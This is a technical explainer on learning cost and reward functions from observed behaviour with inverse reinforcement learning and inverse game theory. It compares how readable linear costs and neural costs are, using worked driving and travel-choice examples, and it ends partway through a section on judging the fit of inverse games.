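# Interpreting neural cost functions learned from agents' behaviour

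## What is a learned cost function, and when can a person read it?

A cost function assigns a number to each situation and action, with lower numbers for those an agent prefers. Engineers often write one by hand and then build a machine to minimise it. To obtain a learned cost function, a researcher instead records how a driver, a pilot or a shopper behaves, assumes that the behaviour serves some objective, and estimates that objective from the record. Inverse reinforcement learning does this for a single agent, while inverse game theory does it for several agents who respond to one another. Researchers using inverse game theory usually assume that the agents have reached a Nash equilibrium, where none of them could gain by changing only their own behaviour.

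A learned cost function can be a weighted sum of three or four named quantities, so a person can see how much each one counts. It can also be a neural cost function, a network with so many parameters that none of them stands for anything by itself. Networks can fit behaviour that short sums cannot, but it is an open question how much a person can learn from one about what the agent wants.

### States, actions and costs

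Most of this work starts from the Markov decision process, a model of acting step by step under uncertainty. At each step the agent is in a state s (for a driver, her own speed and the positions of nearby cars) and takes an action a (brake, accelerate, steer). The world then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing: for each state, a probability for each action. Every step incurs a cost c(s, a), and the agent tries to keep the expected total low:

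total cost of π = expected value of c(s₀, a₀) + γ·c(s₁, a₁) + γ²·c(s₂, a₂) + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later costs count for less. With γ = 0.95, a cost of 4 ten steps ahead counts as about 2.4 now.

Control engineers minimise costs, while researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of algorithms that find good policies by trial and error, maximise rewards. The reward is the negative of the cost, r(s, a) = −c(s, a). A weight of +4 on hard acceleration in a cost becomes −4 in the matching reward, so it is worth checking which convention a paper uses before interpreting its weights.

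### The problem run backwards

The forward problem is to find a policy from known costs, and the inverse problem is to find the costs from a policy or a sample of behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) distinguishes the inverse problem by its data, which include states, actions and next states but not rewards.

Control theorists were the first to study how to infer an objective from behaviour. Kalaba and Bellman (1963), in *An inverse problem in dynamic programming and automatic control*, asked which criterion functions lead to a given optimal policy. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, then fully analysed a narrow case: a linear system with constant coefficients, a single control variable, a linear control law and a quadratic loss. More than one objective usually fits the same behaviour, so Kalman asked for all the performance indices that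 make the control law optimal.

*Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (Russell, 1998) brought the problem into machine learning. According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018), Russell hoped, among other things, to obtain computational models of human and animal behaviour, which are hard to specify by hand. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterised the set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal and derived three algorithms for choosing among them. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows in detail that economists had meanwhile developed much the same methods under the name of dynamic discrete choice.

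A simpler way to learn from demonstrations is to copy them. Behaviour cloning does this by fitting a direct mapping from states to actions, without modelling the expert's objective. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents inverse reinforcement learning as generalising better, because it looks for what matters in the expert's trajectories rather than only mimicking the actions.

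### A cost that a person can read

Arora and Doshi use the example of a car merging onto a congested freeway. A designer could write the reward by hand, giving +1 for an action that brings the car's speed closer to the traffic's near the junction and −1 for an action that does the reverse. That reward covers only matching speed. Keeping a safe distance needs more terms, and somebody has to tune them against each other. Abbeel and Ng (2004) say in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that they can drive competently but do not believe they could confidently write down a reward function for driving well.

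Listing what matters is easier than pricing it. So the analyst names the features, written φ, and lets the data supply the weights, written w:

c(s, a) = w₁·φ₁(s, a) + w₂·φ₂(s, a) + … + wₖ·φₖ(s, a)

This is a linear cost function. "Linear" refers to the weights; the features themselves can be squares, ratios or anything else that a computer can calculate from the state and action. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that recordings of merging drivers gave

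c = 1·(speed error)² + 4·(acceleration)² + 40/gap

where the speed error is the difference from the driver's target speed in metres per second, and the gap is the distance in metres to the nearest car in the lane she is joining. The weights work as exchange rates. Accelerating at 1 m/s² costs 4. A speed error of 2 m/s also costs 4. Letting the gap shrink from 10 m to 5 m raises the last term from 4 to 8, so that costs 4 as well. A driver with this cost function would be indifferent, at that moment, between the three.

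Because the weights in a linear cost function are constant, a policy's total cost is the same weighted sum applied to its discounted feature totals, which Abbeel and Ng call feature expectations. Two driving styles then differ in cost only if they accumulate different amounts of speed error, acceleration or closeness.

Abbeel and Ng tested the idea in a highway simulator where the learner's car went faster than all the others. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm fitted weights on 15 features: five for the car's lateral position, including off the road on either side, and ten for the distance to the closest car in its lane. The weights are rewards, so a positive weight means the driver wants that feature. For the "nice" style, which avoids collisions and favours the right lane, the weights were −0.077 for collisions, +0.032 for the right lane and about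 +0.008 for each of the other two lanes. For the "nasty" style, in which the driver tried to hit as many cars as possible, the collision weight was +0.234, so a person could tell the two styles apart from their weights alone.

The details of the weights are less reliable. The description of the nice style ranks driving off-road last without distinguishing the sides, yet the fitted penalty for leaving the road on the left is more than ten times the penalty on the right. The demonstrator drove off the right side about 7% of the time and never off the left, which probably explains the difference. The weights would then reflect two minutes of one person's driving as much as her priorities. Abbeel and Ng prove that a policy which nearly matches the expert's feature expectations will nearly match the expert's performance, whatever the true weights are (within a bound on their size), but they do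 not guarantee that the weights found are the true ones.

### Behaviour that is only roughly optimal

Real drivers do not minimise anything exactly. If the model allowed only perfect behaviour, a single odd lane change would rule out every sensible cost function. The usual remedy is a model of noisy rationality, in which cheap trajectories are likely and expensive ones are unlikely but possible:

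probability of a trajectory ∝ exp(−cost of the trajectory)

Suppose the merging driver has two options. She can brake at 1 m/s², ending up 1 m/s below her target speed with a 20 m gap, for a cost of 4 + 1 + 2 = 7. Or she can hold her speed and accept a 5 m gap, for a cost of 8. The odds in favour of braking are exp(−7) to exp(−8), or about 2.7 to 1, so the model gives it a probability of 73%. Multiplying all three weights by ten leaves every exchange rate the same, but raises the costs to 70 and 80 and the odds to about 22,000 to 1. In this model, the ratios between the weights determine the trade-offs, and their overall size determines how consistently the driver acts on them. Some authors represent consistency with a separate number. Rawat and Rust divide all values by a noise scale σ, and behaviour becomes exactly optimal as σ shrinks to zero.

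When chance affects what happens next, weighting whole trajectories by exp(−cost) would credit the driver with her luck. The formula then applies to each decision separately. Let Q(s, a) be the cost of taking action a now plus the expected discounted cost of what follows, given that later choices are noisy too. The policy is

π(a | s) = exp(−Q(s, a)) / sum over all actions a′ of exp(−Q(s, a′))

which is the softmax or logit rule. Kang derives it in two ways that have quite different meanings. Economists assume that the agent optimises perfectly but responds to private considerations, different at each decision, that the observer cannot see and treats as random shocks. Machine-learning researchers assume that the agent gets a bonus for keeping its choices spread out (technically, for the entropy of its policy). With the scales matched, Kang proves, both assumptions yield the same policy and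 the same distribution of data, so no quantity of driving logs could tell them apart. An analyst who calls the driver's rarer choices "mistakes" is adding something that the data do not contain. They might equally be good reasons that the sensors missed.

### Learning from comparisons

Demonstrations are not the only evidence. A researcher can show a person two trajectories, A and B, and ask which is better. The standard model of the answer is the Bradley–Terry formula, named after two statisticians who studied paired comparisons:

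probability that A is preferred to B = 1 / (1 + exp(C(A) − C(B)))

Here C is the total cost of a trajectory. This is the softmax rule with two options, so the calculation is the same as for the merging driver. If two trajectories have costs of 7 and 8, the rule predicts that 73% of judgements will favour the one with the lower cost.

Fitting adjusts the weights to make the recorded judgements as probable as possible. Suppose a judge picks the merge that holds speed at a 5 m gap, a choice to which the model had given a probability of only 27%. Each weight then changes in proportion to 0.73 (one minus that probability) times the feature's value in the rejected trajectory minus its value in the chosen one. The rejected merge had more braking and more speed error, so those two weights go up. The chosen merge had the smaller gap, so the weight on 1/gap goes down. Replacing the weighted sum with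 a neural network gives a reward model, a network trained on human preference judgements to score another system's outputs.

A demonstration is evidence of what the driver was trying to achieve, while a comparison is evidence of what the judge approves of, and the driver and the judge may be different people. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) note in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* that some algorithms use both demonstrations and comparisons.

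### Three senses of "interpretable"

*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) defines interpretability as how easily humans can understand and diagnose the reward function. This definition is reasonable, but it combines three abilities, and a person can have some of them without the others.

One sense of reading a cost function is being able to say what each parameter means. The 4 in the merging cost is how much each unit of squared acceleration adds to the cost. But a function can have too many parameters for anyone to read, whatever they stand for. Rawat and Rust describe a route-preference function for Google Maps, estimated from 110 million trips, that has 360 million parameters.

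Another is the ability to predict how the score changes with the situation. Knowing the weights is not enough for this, even in the small example. Losing 5 m of gap adds 4 to the cost when the gap falls from 10 m to 5 m, but only about 0.14 when it falls from 40 m to 35 m. A reader who sees only that the weight on gap is 40 will miss this. Prediction gets harder with more features, and an early, well-known application to helicopter flight, which Arora and Doshi describe, used 24. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) reports that Sanneman and Shah studied how well simple explanations of linear rewards work and how much mental effort they demand. Such studies would have little point if linear rewards were self-explanatory. A person can also predict a network's cost without knowing what any parameter does. If she plots the cost against the gap and finds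 a smooth falling curve, she can predict the effect of tailgating in the situations she plotted.

A person may also want to tell whether the objective matches an intention, which is what most people who audit a learned reward want to know. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, describe the aim as spotting deviations from what the user wanted before deploying the system. The merging cost is very easy to read, yet it has a fault that is easy to miss. At the target speed with a 1 m gap, the cost is 40. At 7 m/s below the target speed with a comfortable 40 m gap, it is 49 + 1 = 50, so the near-collision gets the better score. Nobody who wanted safe merging would accept that, but a reader notices it only by comparing those two situations. An omission is even harder to notice. The formula has no term for a car approaching from behind, and nothing in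 the three weights shows that one is missing.

### Why read the objective and not just watch the policy?

Instead of reading a learned reward, a person can train a policy on it and see how the policy behaves. Michaud and colleagues point out that bad behaviour may mean either that the reward is wrong or that training failed to find a good policy for it. Good behaviour is evidence only about the situations that came up. They give the example, adapted from earlier work, of an agent that learns to drive from recordings of human drivers. An indicator on the dashboard lights up whenever the human brakes, and the agent learns to assign reward to braking when the indicator is on. The light and the braking always occur together in the recordings, so the learned reward looks right on all of them. A person who could see that the reward depends on the indicator would immediately recognise the mistake.

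People also want objectives that stay valid when circumstances change. A small change in the environment, such as noisier controls, can make a policy useless while the reward still applies, an argument that Arora and Doshi trace to Russell. Economists rely on the same property. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, at a rate that has varied little, so past data could hardly show what a tax cut would do. In a study that Rawat and Rust summarise, Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences and then computed how owners would behave under untried tax rates.

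A more ambitious argument is that objectives are easier to understand than the behaviour that serves them. According to Abbeel and Ng, reinforcement learning is founded on the presupposition that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". They find some support in biomechanics, where simple hand-built objectives, such as minimising jerk, account for complicated limb movements. Michaud and colleagues borrow an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a friend drives a passenger to the airport through a city the passenger doesn't know. The passenger cannot predict a single turn, but he can predict that they will arrive.

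The argument works well for airports but is weaker in general. Michaud and colleagues themselves expect human objectives to be too complicated to describe by hand. They argue instead that as agents become more capable, their policies should become much more complex while their objectives stay roughly as complex as before, but they offer no measurement of this. An objective that is short in English can also take a lot of code to specify. Abbeel and Ng remark that a driver may really be maximising "personal happiness", which nobody knows how to compute from the positions of cars.

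The most serious limit is that the learned objective may be complicated even if the agent's true objective is simple. Rawat and Rust give a reward that fits any behaviour perfectly, r(s, a) = log π(a | s), which as a cost is −log π(a | s). To see why, suppose every state has value 0. Then Q equals the cost, −log π(a | s), the softmax rule gives back π(a | s), and since the probabilities in each state sum to 1, the value of every state is log 1 = 0, as supposed. This cost is the policy in different notation, so it is exactly as complicated as the behaviour it was meant to explain. It is also useless for the Danish question, because it implies that the agent will behave the same way however the consequences of its actions change.

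The analyst, not the data alone, makes a learned objective simple, either by allowing only a short list of features or by penalising complexity. Ng and Russell penalised the total size of the rewards. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) explains that this penalty pushes the reward to zero in all but a few states.

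## How is a neural network fitted to one agent's behaviour, and what is lost?

An analyst who picks the features of a linear cost decides in advance what the driver can care about, and in what form. Suppose drivers mind a short gap mainly when they are closing quickly on the car ahead. A sum with one term for the gap and one for speed cannot express that, whatever its weights. A neural cost function can, because a network can learn combinations of its inputs that nobody specified. Its parameters, usually written θ, take the place of the weights. Researchers fit them as before, by searching for the values that make the recorded behaviour most probable.

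### Solving, comparing and sending the difference back

Most of these methods descend from maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Ziebart and colleagues proposed in 2008 for linear rewards. Many probability distributions over trajectories would reproduce a driver's average speed error, acceleration and closeness. The method picks the one with the highest entropy, which adds the least information beyond those averages. That distribution is the same exp(−cost) model that described the merging driver. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondruska and Posner, 2015) replaced the linear reward with a neural network. Its algorithm works with rewards on a finite set of states and repeats three steps until the reward stops changing.

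It begins by solving for the policy that goes with the current reward. In terms of rewards, the value of an action is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · expected value of log(sum over a′ of exp(Q(s′, a′)))

where s′ is the next state. The softmax rule, now with exp(Q) because Q counts rewards, gives the policy. Since Q appears on both sides, the algorithm starts from a guess and applies the equation repeatedly. Kang proves that each sweep through the states multiplies the largest error by at most γ. With γ = 0.95, about 90 sweeps bring the error down to 1% of its initial size.

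Next, the algorithm computes the expected number of visits to each state under this policy. It takes the distribution of starting states, moves the probability forward one step at a time using the policy and the known dynamics, and adds up each state's probability over all the steps.

Finally, it compares these expected visits with the visits in the recordings and changes the parameters in the direction

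sum over states s of (observed visits to s − expected visits to s) × ∂r(s)/∂θ

The first factor is positive where the agent went more often than expected under the current reward, so the reward there should rise. The second factor measures how much each parameter affects the reward in that state. Backpropagation, the standard method for training networks, computes this factor for all the parameters together.

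Suppose that, out of 100 recorded merges, 50 ended with a 20 m gap, 40 with a 10 m gap and 10 with a 5 m gap, while the current policy would produce 30, 40 and 30. Subtracting the policy's frequencies from the recorded ones gives +0.2, 0 and −0.2. If the reward were −w/gap, its derivative with respect to w would be −1/gap, and the gradient would be 0.2 × (−1/20) + (−0.2) × (−1/5) = +0.03. The update therefore raises w, which penalises closeness more heavily. With a network, backpropagation starts from the same three differences at the output and adjusts thousands of parameters slightly.

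For a linear reward, the derivative with respect to each weight is the corresponding feature, so fitting stops when the policy's average feature totals equal the driver's, even if the two visit different states. With a sufficiently flexible network, fitting can continue until the policy visits each state as often as the driver did. This closer match is an advantage, but it also risks fitting coincidences in a short recording. If the driver happened never to leave a 15 m gap, the network can assign a low reward to 15 m gaps.

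*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) shows that, for linear rewards, the objective behind this visit-matching rule is convex in the weights, so it has no false minima where a search could get stuck. (This objective is equivalent to the likelihood when the dynamics are deterministic, but when chance affects the next state, the two agree only in the limit of unlimited data.) With a neural network, the objective is no longer convex in the weights, and two training runs on the same recordings can reach different solutions.

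### When nobody can solve for the policy

A robot arm has no finite list of states to sweep through, and its engineers may not know exactly how a plate behaves when it touches a rack. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, replaced the exact solution with samples. The difficulty lies in the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one:

probability of trajectory τ = exp(−c(τ)) / Z, where Z is the total of exp(−c(τ)) over all possible trajectories

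An arm has too many possible trajectories to sum over. But a controller can produce some of them, and if it produces τ with probability q(τ), then weighting each sample by exp(−c(τ))/q(τ) corrects for how often the controller produces that trajectory. Suppose a controller produces a trajectory of cost 7 one time in ten, and one of cost 8 the other nine times. In ten typical samples, the one with cost 7 gets a weight of exp(−7)/0.1 and the nine with cost 8 get exp(−8)/0.9 each. The totals are in the ratio 2.7 to 1, which gives the cost-7 trajectory its correct probability of 73%, even though it was rare in the sample.

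The parameter update then has the same form as before. It lowers the cost of the demonstrations and raises the cost of the samples, especially those with large weights.

The correction works badly if the controller almost never produces good trajectories, since a few lucky samples then carry nearly all the weight. So Finn and colleagues repeatedly ran the controller on the robot, used the samples to update the cost, and improved the controller slightly against the new cost. As the controller got better at the task, its samples concentrated where the cost was low, which is where they are needed to estimate Z. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a later, related method, trains the cost as part of a classifier that separates demonstrations from samples.

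With small batches, training often diverged unless Finn and colleagues added the demonstrations to the samples. If no sample resembles a demonstration, the network can lower the demonstration's cost towards minus infinity without increasing the estimated Z.

They also found that penalising large parameters, the usual way to keep a linear cost simple, was often not enough for a network. They added two penalties, one on abrupt changes in the cost from moment to moment and one on demonstrations whose cost fails to fall as the task proceeds. Both are sensible for a robot reaching for a target. But if a later plot of the cost slopes smoothly down to the goal, that slope is partly a result of these penalties, so we cannot treat it as a discovery about the demonstrator.

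### What the network gains

Wulfmeier and colleagues built a benchmark that isolates the advantage. Each cell in a grid is blue or red, and its reward depends on the 3 × 3 block centred on it: +1 if exactly four of the nine cells are blue, −1 if exactly five are, and 0 otherwise. The features are nine yes-or-no values, one for the colour of each cell in the block.

No linear reward on those features is right. Averaged over all the patterns with n blue cells, a weighted sum is a straight line in n, and no straight line passes through 0 at n = 3, +1 at n = 4 and −1 at n = 5. A network needs only four hidden units:

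r = max(0, n − 3) − 3·max(0, n − 4) + 3·max(0, n − 5) − max(0, n − 6)

This gives 1 at four, 1·2 − 3·1 = −1 at five, and 0 everywhere else. An analyst who already knew the rule could define the feature "exactly four are blue" and go back to a linear reward, but with the network she doesn't need to know the rule beforehand.

Finn and colleagues tested the same advantage outside grids, on a PR2 robot. People guided its arm by hand through 25 to 30 demonstrations of pouring almonds from one cup into another, and the robot had to locate the target cup from camera features. The controller produced by training succeeded in 84.7% of attempts with a neural cost and in none with a simpler cost that was quadratic in the raw inputs. The comparison somewhat favours the neural cost, because the simpler one had no hand-designed features, and a good engineer might have found some that worked. On the other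 task, placing a plate in a rack, the robot cracked a plate when the researchers tried a cost they had written by hand.

The pouring result has a side that matters more for interpretation. When Finn and colleagues kept the learned cost and trained a fresh controller to minimise it, success fell to 34%. The cost had guided one controller to a good solution but described the task only near the trajectories it had seen. They suggest "retaining the learned policy, and discarding the cost function" in such cases. That is fine for pouring almonds. For anyone who wanted the cost as an account of what the demonstrator was after, it means that the account fails in about two attempts out of three. (For the plate, both controllers succeeded every time.)

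To test how much a network adds when good features are available, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Energy-Based Continuous Inverse Optimal Control*, compared three costs on recordings from an autonomous vehicle on a Massachusetts highway. All three used the same ten hand-designed features, including distance to the lane centre, difference from the speed limit, size of the steering input and distance to the nearest obstacle. The first cost was a weighted sum of the features. The second passed them through a multilayer network at each time step. The third was a convolutional network that took in the features of all 40 time steps together. To predict a trajectory, the researchers started from a sequence of steering and acceleration commands and changed it 64 times, each time taking a small step towards lower cost and adding random noise.

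The errors below are root-mean-square distances in metres between predicted and actual positions. The first row is a baseline that keeps the car at constant speed without steering.

| Prediction | After 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.340 | 0.544 | 1.023 |
| Linear cost | 0.255 | 0.401 | 0.637 |
| Multilayer network | 0.237 | 0.379 | 0.607 |
| Convolutional network | 0.234 | 0.372 | 0.572 |

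Both networks had lower error than the linear cost at every horizon. At three seconds, the convolutional network's error was 6.5 cm (about 10%) lower than the linear cost's, which was itself 39 cm lower than the baseline's. The choice of algorithm mattered more than the network. When Xu and colleagues replaced noisy sampling with a standard trajectory optimiser, the linear cost's error at three seconds rose from 0.637 m to 0.786 m. They don't report the spread over repeated training runs, so the smaller differences in their table could partly be due to chance.

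On this highway, a readable cost function loses a few centimetres of accuracy. Highway driving is a favourable case because engineers have known for decades what to measure, whereas no comparable list exists for almonds.

The convolutional network also loses the cost of each individual step, because it scores a four-second trajectory as a whole and no longer sums c(s, a) over steps. We can only calculate how the total cost would change if a given moment were different.

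### What a person can no longer read

A neural network can replace the weighted sum as the merging driver's cost function. Its inputs are speed error, acceleration and gap. With two hidden layers of 64 units, the default width in Xu and colleagues' experiments, it has 4,481 parameters, compared with three for the weighted sum.

The main obstacle to interpreting the network's parameters is that different values can produce the same function. For example, a hidden unit might output max(0, 10 − gap) and feed into the cost with a weight of 0.8, so at a 5 m gap it contributes 5 × 0.8 = 4. If we multiply the unit's input weights and bias by ten, it outputs max(0, 100 − 10·gap). If we also divide its output weight by ten, to 0.08, it contributes 50 × 0.08 at a 5 m gap, which is still 4. The contribution is also unchanged at every other gap, so neither 0.8 nor 0.08 measures how much the gap matters.

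Swapping two units in the same layer, along with their connections, also changes the parameters at those positions without changing the cost the network assigns to any situation. A layer of 64 units can be ordered in about 10⁸⁹ ways. A statement like "parameter 212 is large" therefore depends on the order that training happened to produce.

The network's parameters have no meaning individually, so the network doesn't allow several interpretations that the weighted sum did. For example, no ratio between two of its parameters gives an exchange rate like the 4 to 1 between squared acceleration and squared speed error.

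A neural network also loses the guarantee that comes with the sign of a weight. A weight of +40 on 1/gap ensures that widening the gap never raises the cost. With a network, the cost can fall as the gap widens to 30 m and then start to rise, simply because few recordings had gaps that wide.

Standard errors are also harder to obtain for a network. For a linear reward, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour set out the classical result that, with n recorded trajectories and data that are enough to distinguish the weights, the estimated weights follow a bell curve around their target, with a width that shrinks like 1/√n. If 100 merges give a weight of 4 with a standard error of 0.5, then 400 merges should give a standard error of about 0.25. The width depends on how sharply the fit worsens as a weight changes. In the network, the rescaling trick means that some combinations of parameters can change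 without affecting the fit, so the usual formula doesn't apply. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave extending their own results beyond linear rewards to future work. An analyst can still put error bars on the network's outputs, for example by refitting it on resampled recordings, but these outputs form a curve, and she has to decide which points on it she cares about.

An engineer would probably first notice that she can no longer edit the cost function directly. Raising the gap weight in the merging cost from 40 to 60 stops it ranking a near-collision above slow driving with plenty of room, because the near-collision now scores 60 and the slow driving 50.5. She also knows exactly what else has changed, since the penalty for every gap is now half as large again. The network has no single number she can change to get this effect, so she has to collect more demonstrations, retrain with a penalty,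 or add a readable term of her own.

### Exchange rates from gradients

The function itself remains available, and a computer can differentiate it with respect to its inputs as easily as with respect to its parameters. This gives back a local version of the exchange rate:

extra speed error worth one more metre of gap = −(∂c/∂gap) / (∂c/∂speed error)

In the weighted sum, the derivative with respect to the gap is −40/gap², and with respect to speed error it is twice the error. At a speed error of 2 m/s and a gap of 10 m, the rate is 0.4/4, so the driver would accept 0.1 m/s more speed error for another metre of room. At a gap of 5 m it is 1.6/4, or 0.4 m/s. Local rates vary from state to state even in a linear cost, but there three weights determine all of them. In a network the analyst has to compute them state by state, and a rate at one gap implies nothing about the rate at the next. (The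 same derivatives, drawn over the inputs of an image network, make a saliency map.)

The most thorough trial of this idea comes from transport economics. A traveller choosing a mode of transport is a one-step case of the agents discussed so far. Nothing follows the choice, so Q is just the reward, which economists call utility. In *Deep Neural Networks for Choice Analysis*, Wang, Wang and Zhao (2018) used 8,418 observations from a Singapore survey in which people chose between walking, public transport, ride-hailing, an autonomous vehicle and driving. The data had 25 variables, including costs, times, age and income. They trained networks to predict the choices, then used the networks to compute the quantities that economists usually take from the coefficients of a logit model, the networks' linear counterpart.

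The value of time is the amount a person would pay to save an hour of travel. In a logit model, it is the ratio of two coefficients. Wang and colleagues calculated it from a neural network for each person by dividing the derivative of the choice probability with respect to travel time by the derivative with respect to cost. In one trained network, the median was $26.8 an hour on the training data and $27.8 on the test data.

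That number is plausible, but it has only been checked loosely. Wang and colleagues compare it with the average American wage, although the respondents were in Singapore, and previous studies are consistent with anything from about $6 to $70. The individual values are less plausible, with a sizeable share of people having a negative value of time, as if they would pay to travel longer. The value of time is a ratio of two derivatives, so an error in either one makes it wrong, and it becomes extremely large when the denominator is close to zero.

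Wang and colleagues then retrained the network 100 times on the same data with the same settings. Three of these networks predicted 60.2%, 59.5% and 58.6% of unseen choices correctly, so their accuracy gives little reason to prefer one. But they differed a lot in how they related travellers' choices to cost. In one, the probability of driving fell from 96.6% to 7.8% as the cost of driving rose from $7 to $9. In another, the probability of driving increased once the cost passed $25, where the survey had few observations.

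Elasticities, the percentage change in a probability when a variable changes by 1%, showed the same instability. The elasticity of the probability of walking with respect to walking time averaged −5.3 over the 100 networks, which has the right sign, but the standard deviation was 6.9. Unlike the standard error of a linear weight, this spread comes only from the random starting points of training, and would remain even if the survey covered the whole population.

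Averaging over the networks helped, but the averaged model still implausibly predicted that people would turn away from public transport as the cost of driving rose above $20. Averages over both people and networks were much more stable. The predicted share of drivers was 46.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points between networks, and the true share was 44.5%. So an analyst can put some trust in what such a network implies for a population, less in its average slopes, and very little in the slope for one person in one network.

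A companion paper with the same main title, *Deep Neural Networks for Choice Analysis* (2018), calls the move from reading parameters to reading functions "both inevitable and desirable". It measures how well a model supports interpretation by the average squared difference between the true and estimated choice probabilities. This standard is lenient, because a model can meet it and still have the wrong slopes. For example, adding a ripple of 0.01·sin(100x) to a probability curve moves the curve by at most one percentage point but changes its slope by up to 1 in either direction. The ripple would barely change the measure, but every exchange rate computed from the slope could be nonsense.

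Another difficulty in problems with many steps is that costs with different gradients can produce exactly the same behaviour. Potential shaping is the best-known example.

### Linear weights can mislead too

The weights of a linear cost are not necessarily accurate. Wang and colleagues' logit model had readable coefficients, but it predicted that 68.6% of people would drive when only 44.5% did. The exact exchange rates between its coefficients are of limited use when its predictions of what people choose are so far off. However, this model may have been a weak benchmark. If a logit model has a free constant for each mode of travel, the "observed minus expected" rule adjusts each constant until the predicted share equals the observed one, so a fully fitted model should reproduce the shares almost exactly. Wang and colleagues did not try richer logit models.

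Correlated features can make the weights misleading in a subtler way. Suppose the analyst adds a term for headway, the time it takes to cover the gap, and all the recorded cars travel at 30 m/s. Then 1/headway is always 30/gap. A cost of 40/gap is identical to 100/gap − 2/headway, because 2/headway equals 60/gap, but someone reading the second version would conclude that the driver likes short headways. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that two sets of weights produce the same behaviour if and only if their difference lies in a direction along which the fitting objective has no curvature. An analyst can check for this in a way that isn't available with a network, because when two features are nearly proportional, the curvature in that direction is nearly zero and the standard errors become huge.

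Fitted weights can also mislead because of their units. Before fitting, Xu and colleagues divided each feature by its mean, separately for each of their two datasets. This makes fitting easier, but each weight is then relative to the feature's mean in that dataset. Suppose squared acceleration averages 0.5 on a quiet highway and 2 on a busy one, and its fitted weight is 2 on both. In physical units the weights are 2/0.5 = 4 and 2/2 = 1, so the drivers on the quiet highway mind acceleration four times as much, even though the fitted weights are equal.

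Missing features are harder to deal with than either. If a driver avoids braking partly because somebody is close behind her, which the merging cost leaves out, the fit will probably account for that reluctance by raising the weight on acceleration. The weight might come out as 6 when her own dislike of braking is worth 4, and the learned cost would then overstate her reluctance to brake on an empty road. More data does not help. When the true objective lies outside the model, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's estimate converges to the best-fitting weights inside it, so the standard error would shrink while the estimate stayed near 6.

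A neural network can correct for a wrong formula more easily than for a missing input. Given only speed error, acceleration and gap, it cannot take the car behind into account any more than a formula with the same inputs can. The convolutional network fitted to the Massachusetts data could derive closing speed from the distances at successive moments, which a weighted sum of the features at a single moment cannot do. But none of the three costs could reflect information that the ten features did not capture, directly or indirectly.

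## How are costs learned when agents respond to one another?

The methods described so far treat other cars as part of the environment. But the driver behind the gap may slow down to let the merging driver in or speed up to keep her out, depending partly on what he expects her to do. If he always makes room, her recorded merges will all have comfortable gaps, and a single-agent fit will attribute those gaps to her caution instead of his. To tell their costs apart, an analyst has to model both drivers' choices together.

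### Games and their equilibria

A dynamic game extends the Markov decision process to several players. All of them act at every step, the next state depends on all their actions, and each player i has a cost function Jᵢ that can depend on what everybody does. Since one player's best action depends on the others' actions, the Nash equilibrium takes the place of the optimal policy. Formally, strategies u₁*, u₂*, … form one if, for every player i and every alternative strategy uᵢ,

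Jᵢ(uᵢ*, the others' u*) ≤ Jᵢ(uᵢ, the others' u*)

A game with a single step is enough to show most of what follows. Two drivers in neighbouring lanes choose speeds x₁ and x₂, in metres per second above the speed limit. Each has a preferred speed and also dislikes driving at a different speed from the other:

J₁ = (x₁ − g)² + w(x₁ − x₂)²

J₂ = (x₂ − h)² + v(x₂ − x₁)²

Setting the derivative of J₁ to zero gives driver 1's best response, x₁ = (g + w·x₂)/(1 + w), which is a weighted average of her preferred speed and her neighbour's actual speed. Driver 2's best response has the same form. With preferred speeds g = 0 and h = 4 and with w = v = 0.5, both drivers are at their best responses when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, so neither can lower their own cost by changing only their own speed. Driver 1 would prefer to drive at the limit but exceeds it by 1 m/s, and driver 2 would prefer to exceed it by 4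 m/s but exceeds it by only 3 m/s.

When a game lasts several steps, we have to assume what information the players act on. In an open-loop equilibrium, each player commits to a whole sequence of actions at the start, while in a feedback equilibrium, each player follows a rule for choosing an action based on the current state at every step. A game can have more than one equilibrium. At a narrow merge, each driver may prefer to go first but would rather yield than collide, so either driver going first is an equilibrium under the same costs.

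### Running the game backwards

In an inverse game, the analyst observes behaviour, assumes it is an equilibrium, and looks for costs that make it one. Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* that a useless answer always exists, because if every outcome is worth zero to every player, nobody can gain by deviating and any behaviour is an equilibrium. Analysts exclude this answer by restricting the costs to a family with a few parameters and fixing their scale, for example by requiring positive weights that sum to one. In the speed game, the fixed coefficient of 1 on (x₁ − g)² sets the scale.

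The inferred costs also depend on which kind of equilibrium is assumed. Inga, Bischoff and colleagues (2019), in *Inverse Dynamic Games Based on Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend the maximum entropy method to several players with linear costs. They need separate procedures for cooperating players, open-loop equilibria and feedback equilibria. Suppose the two drivers with speeds 1 and 3 were cooperating to minimise J₁ + J₂. With the same preferred speeds of 0 and 4, the data now imply w + v = 0.5, whereas the Nash assumption gave 0.5 for each driver. The total concern for matching speeds is halved because each cooperating driver also counts the other's discomfort. We also cannot tell from the recordings how the 0.5 is divided between the drivers, since only the sum affects their behaviour.

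### What counts as a good fit

Suppose the analyst records speeds of 1.2 and 3, but the costs above have their equilibrium at 1 and 3. She can measure the misfit by the slope of a player's cost, by the distance from the recorded speeds to the equilibrium, or by how much the players could lower their costs by deviating.

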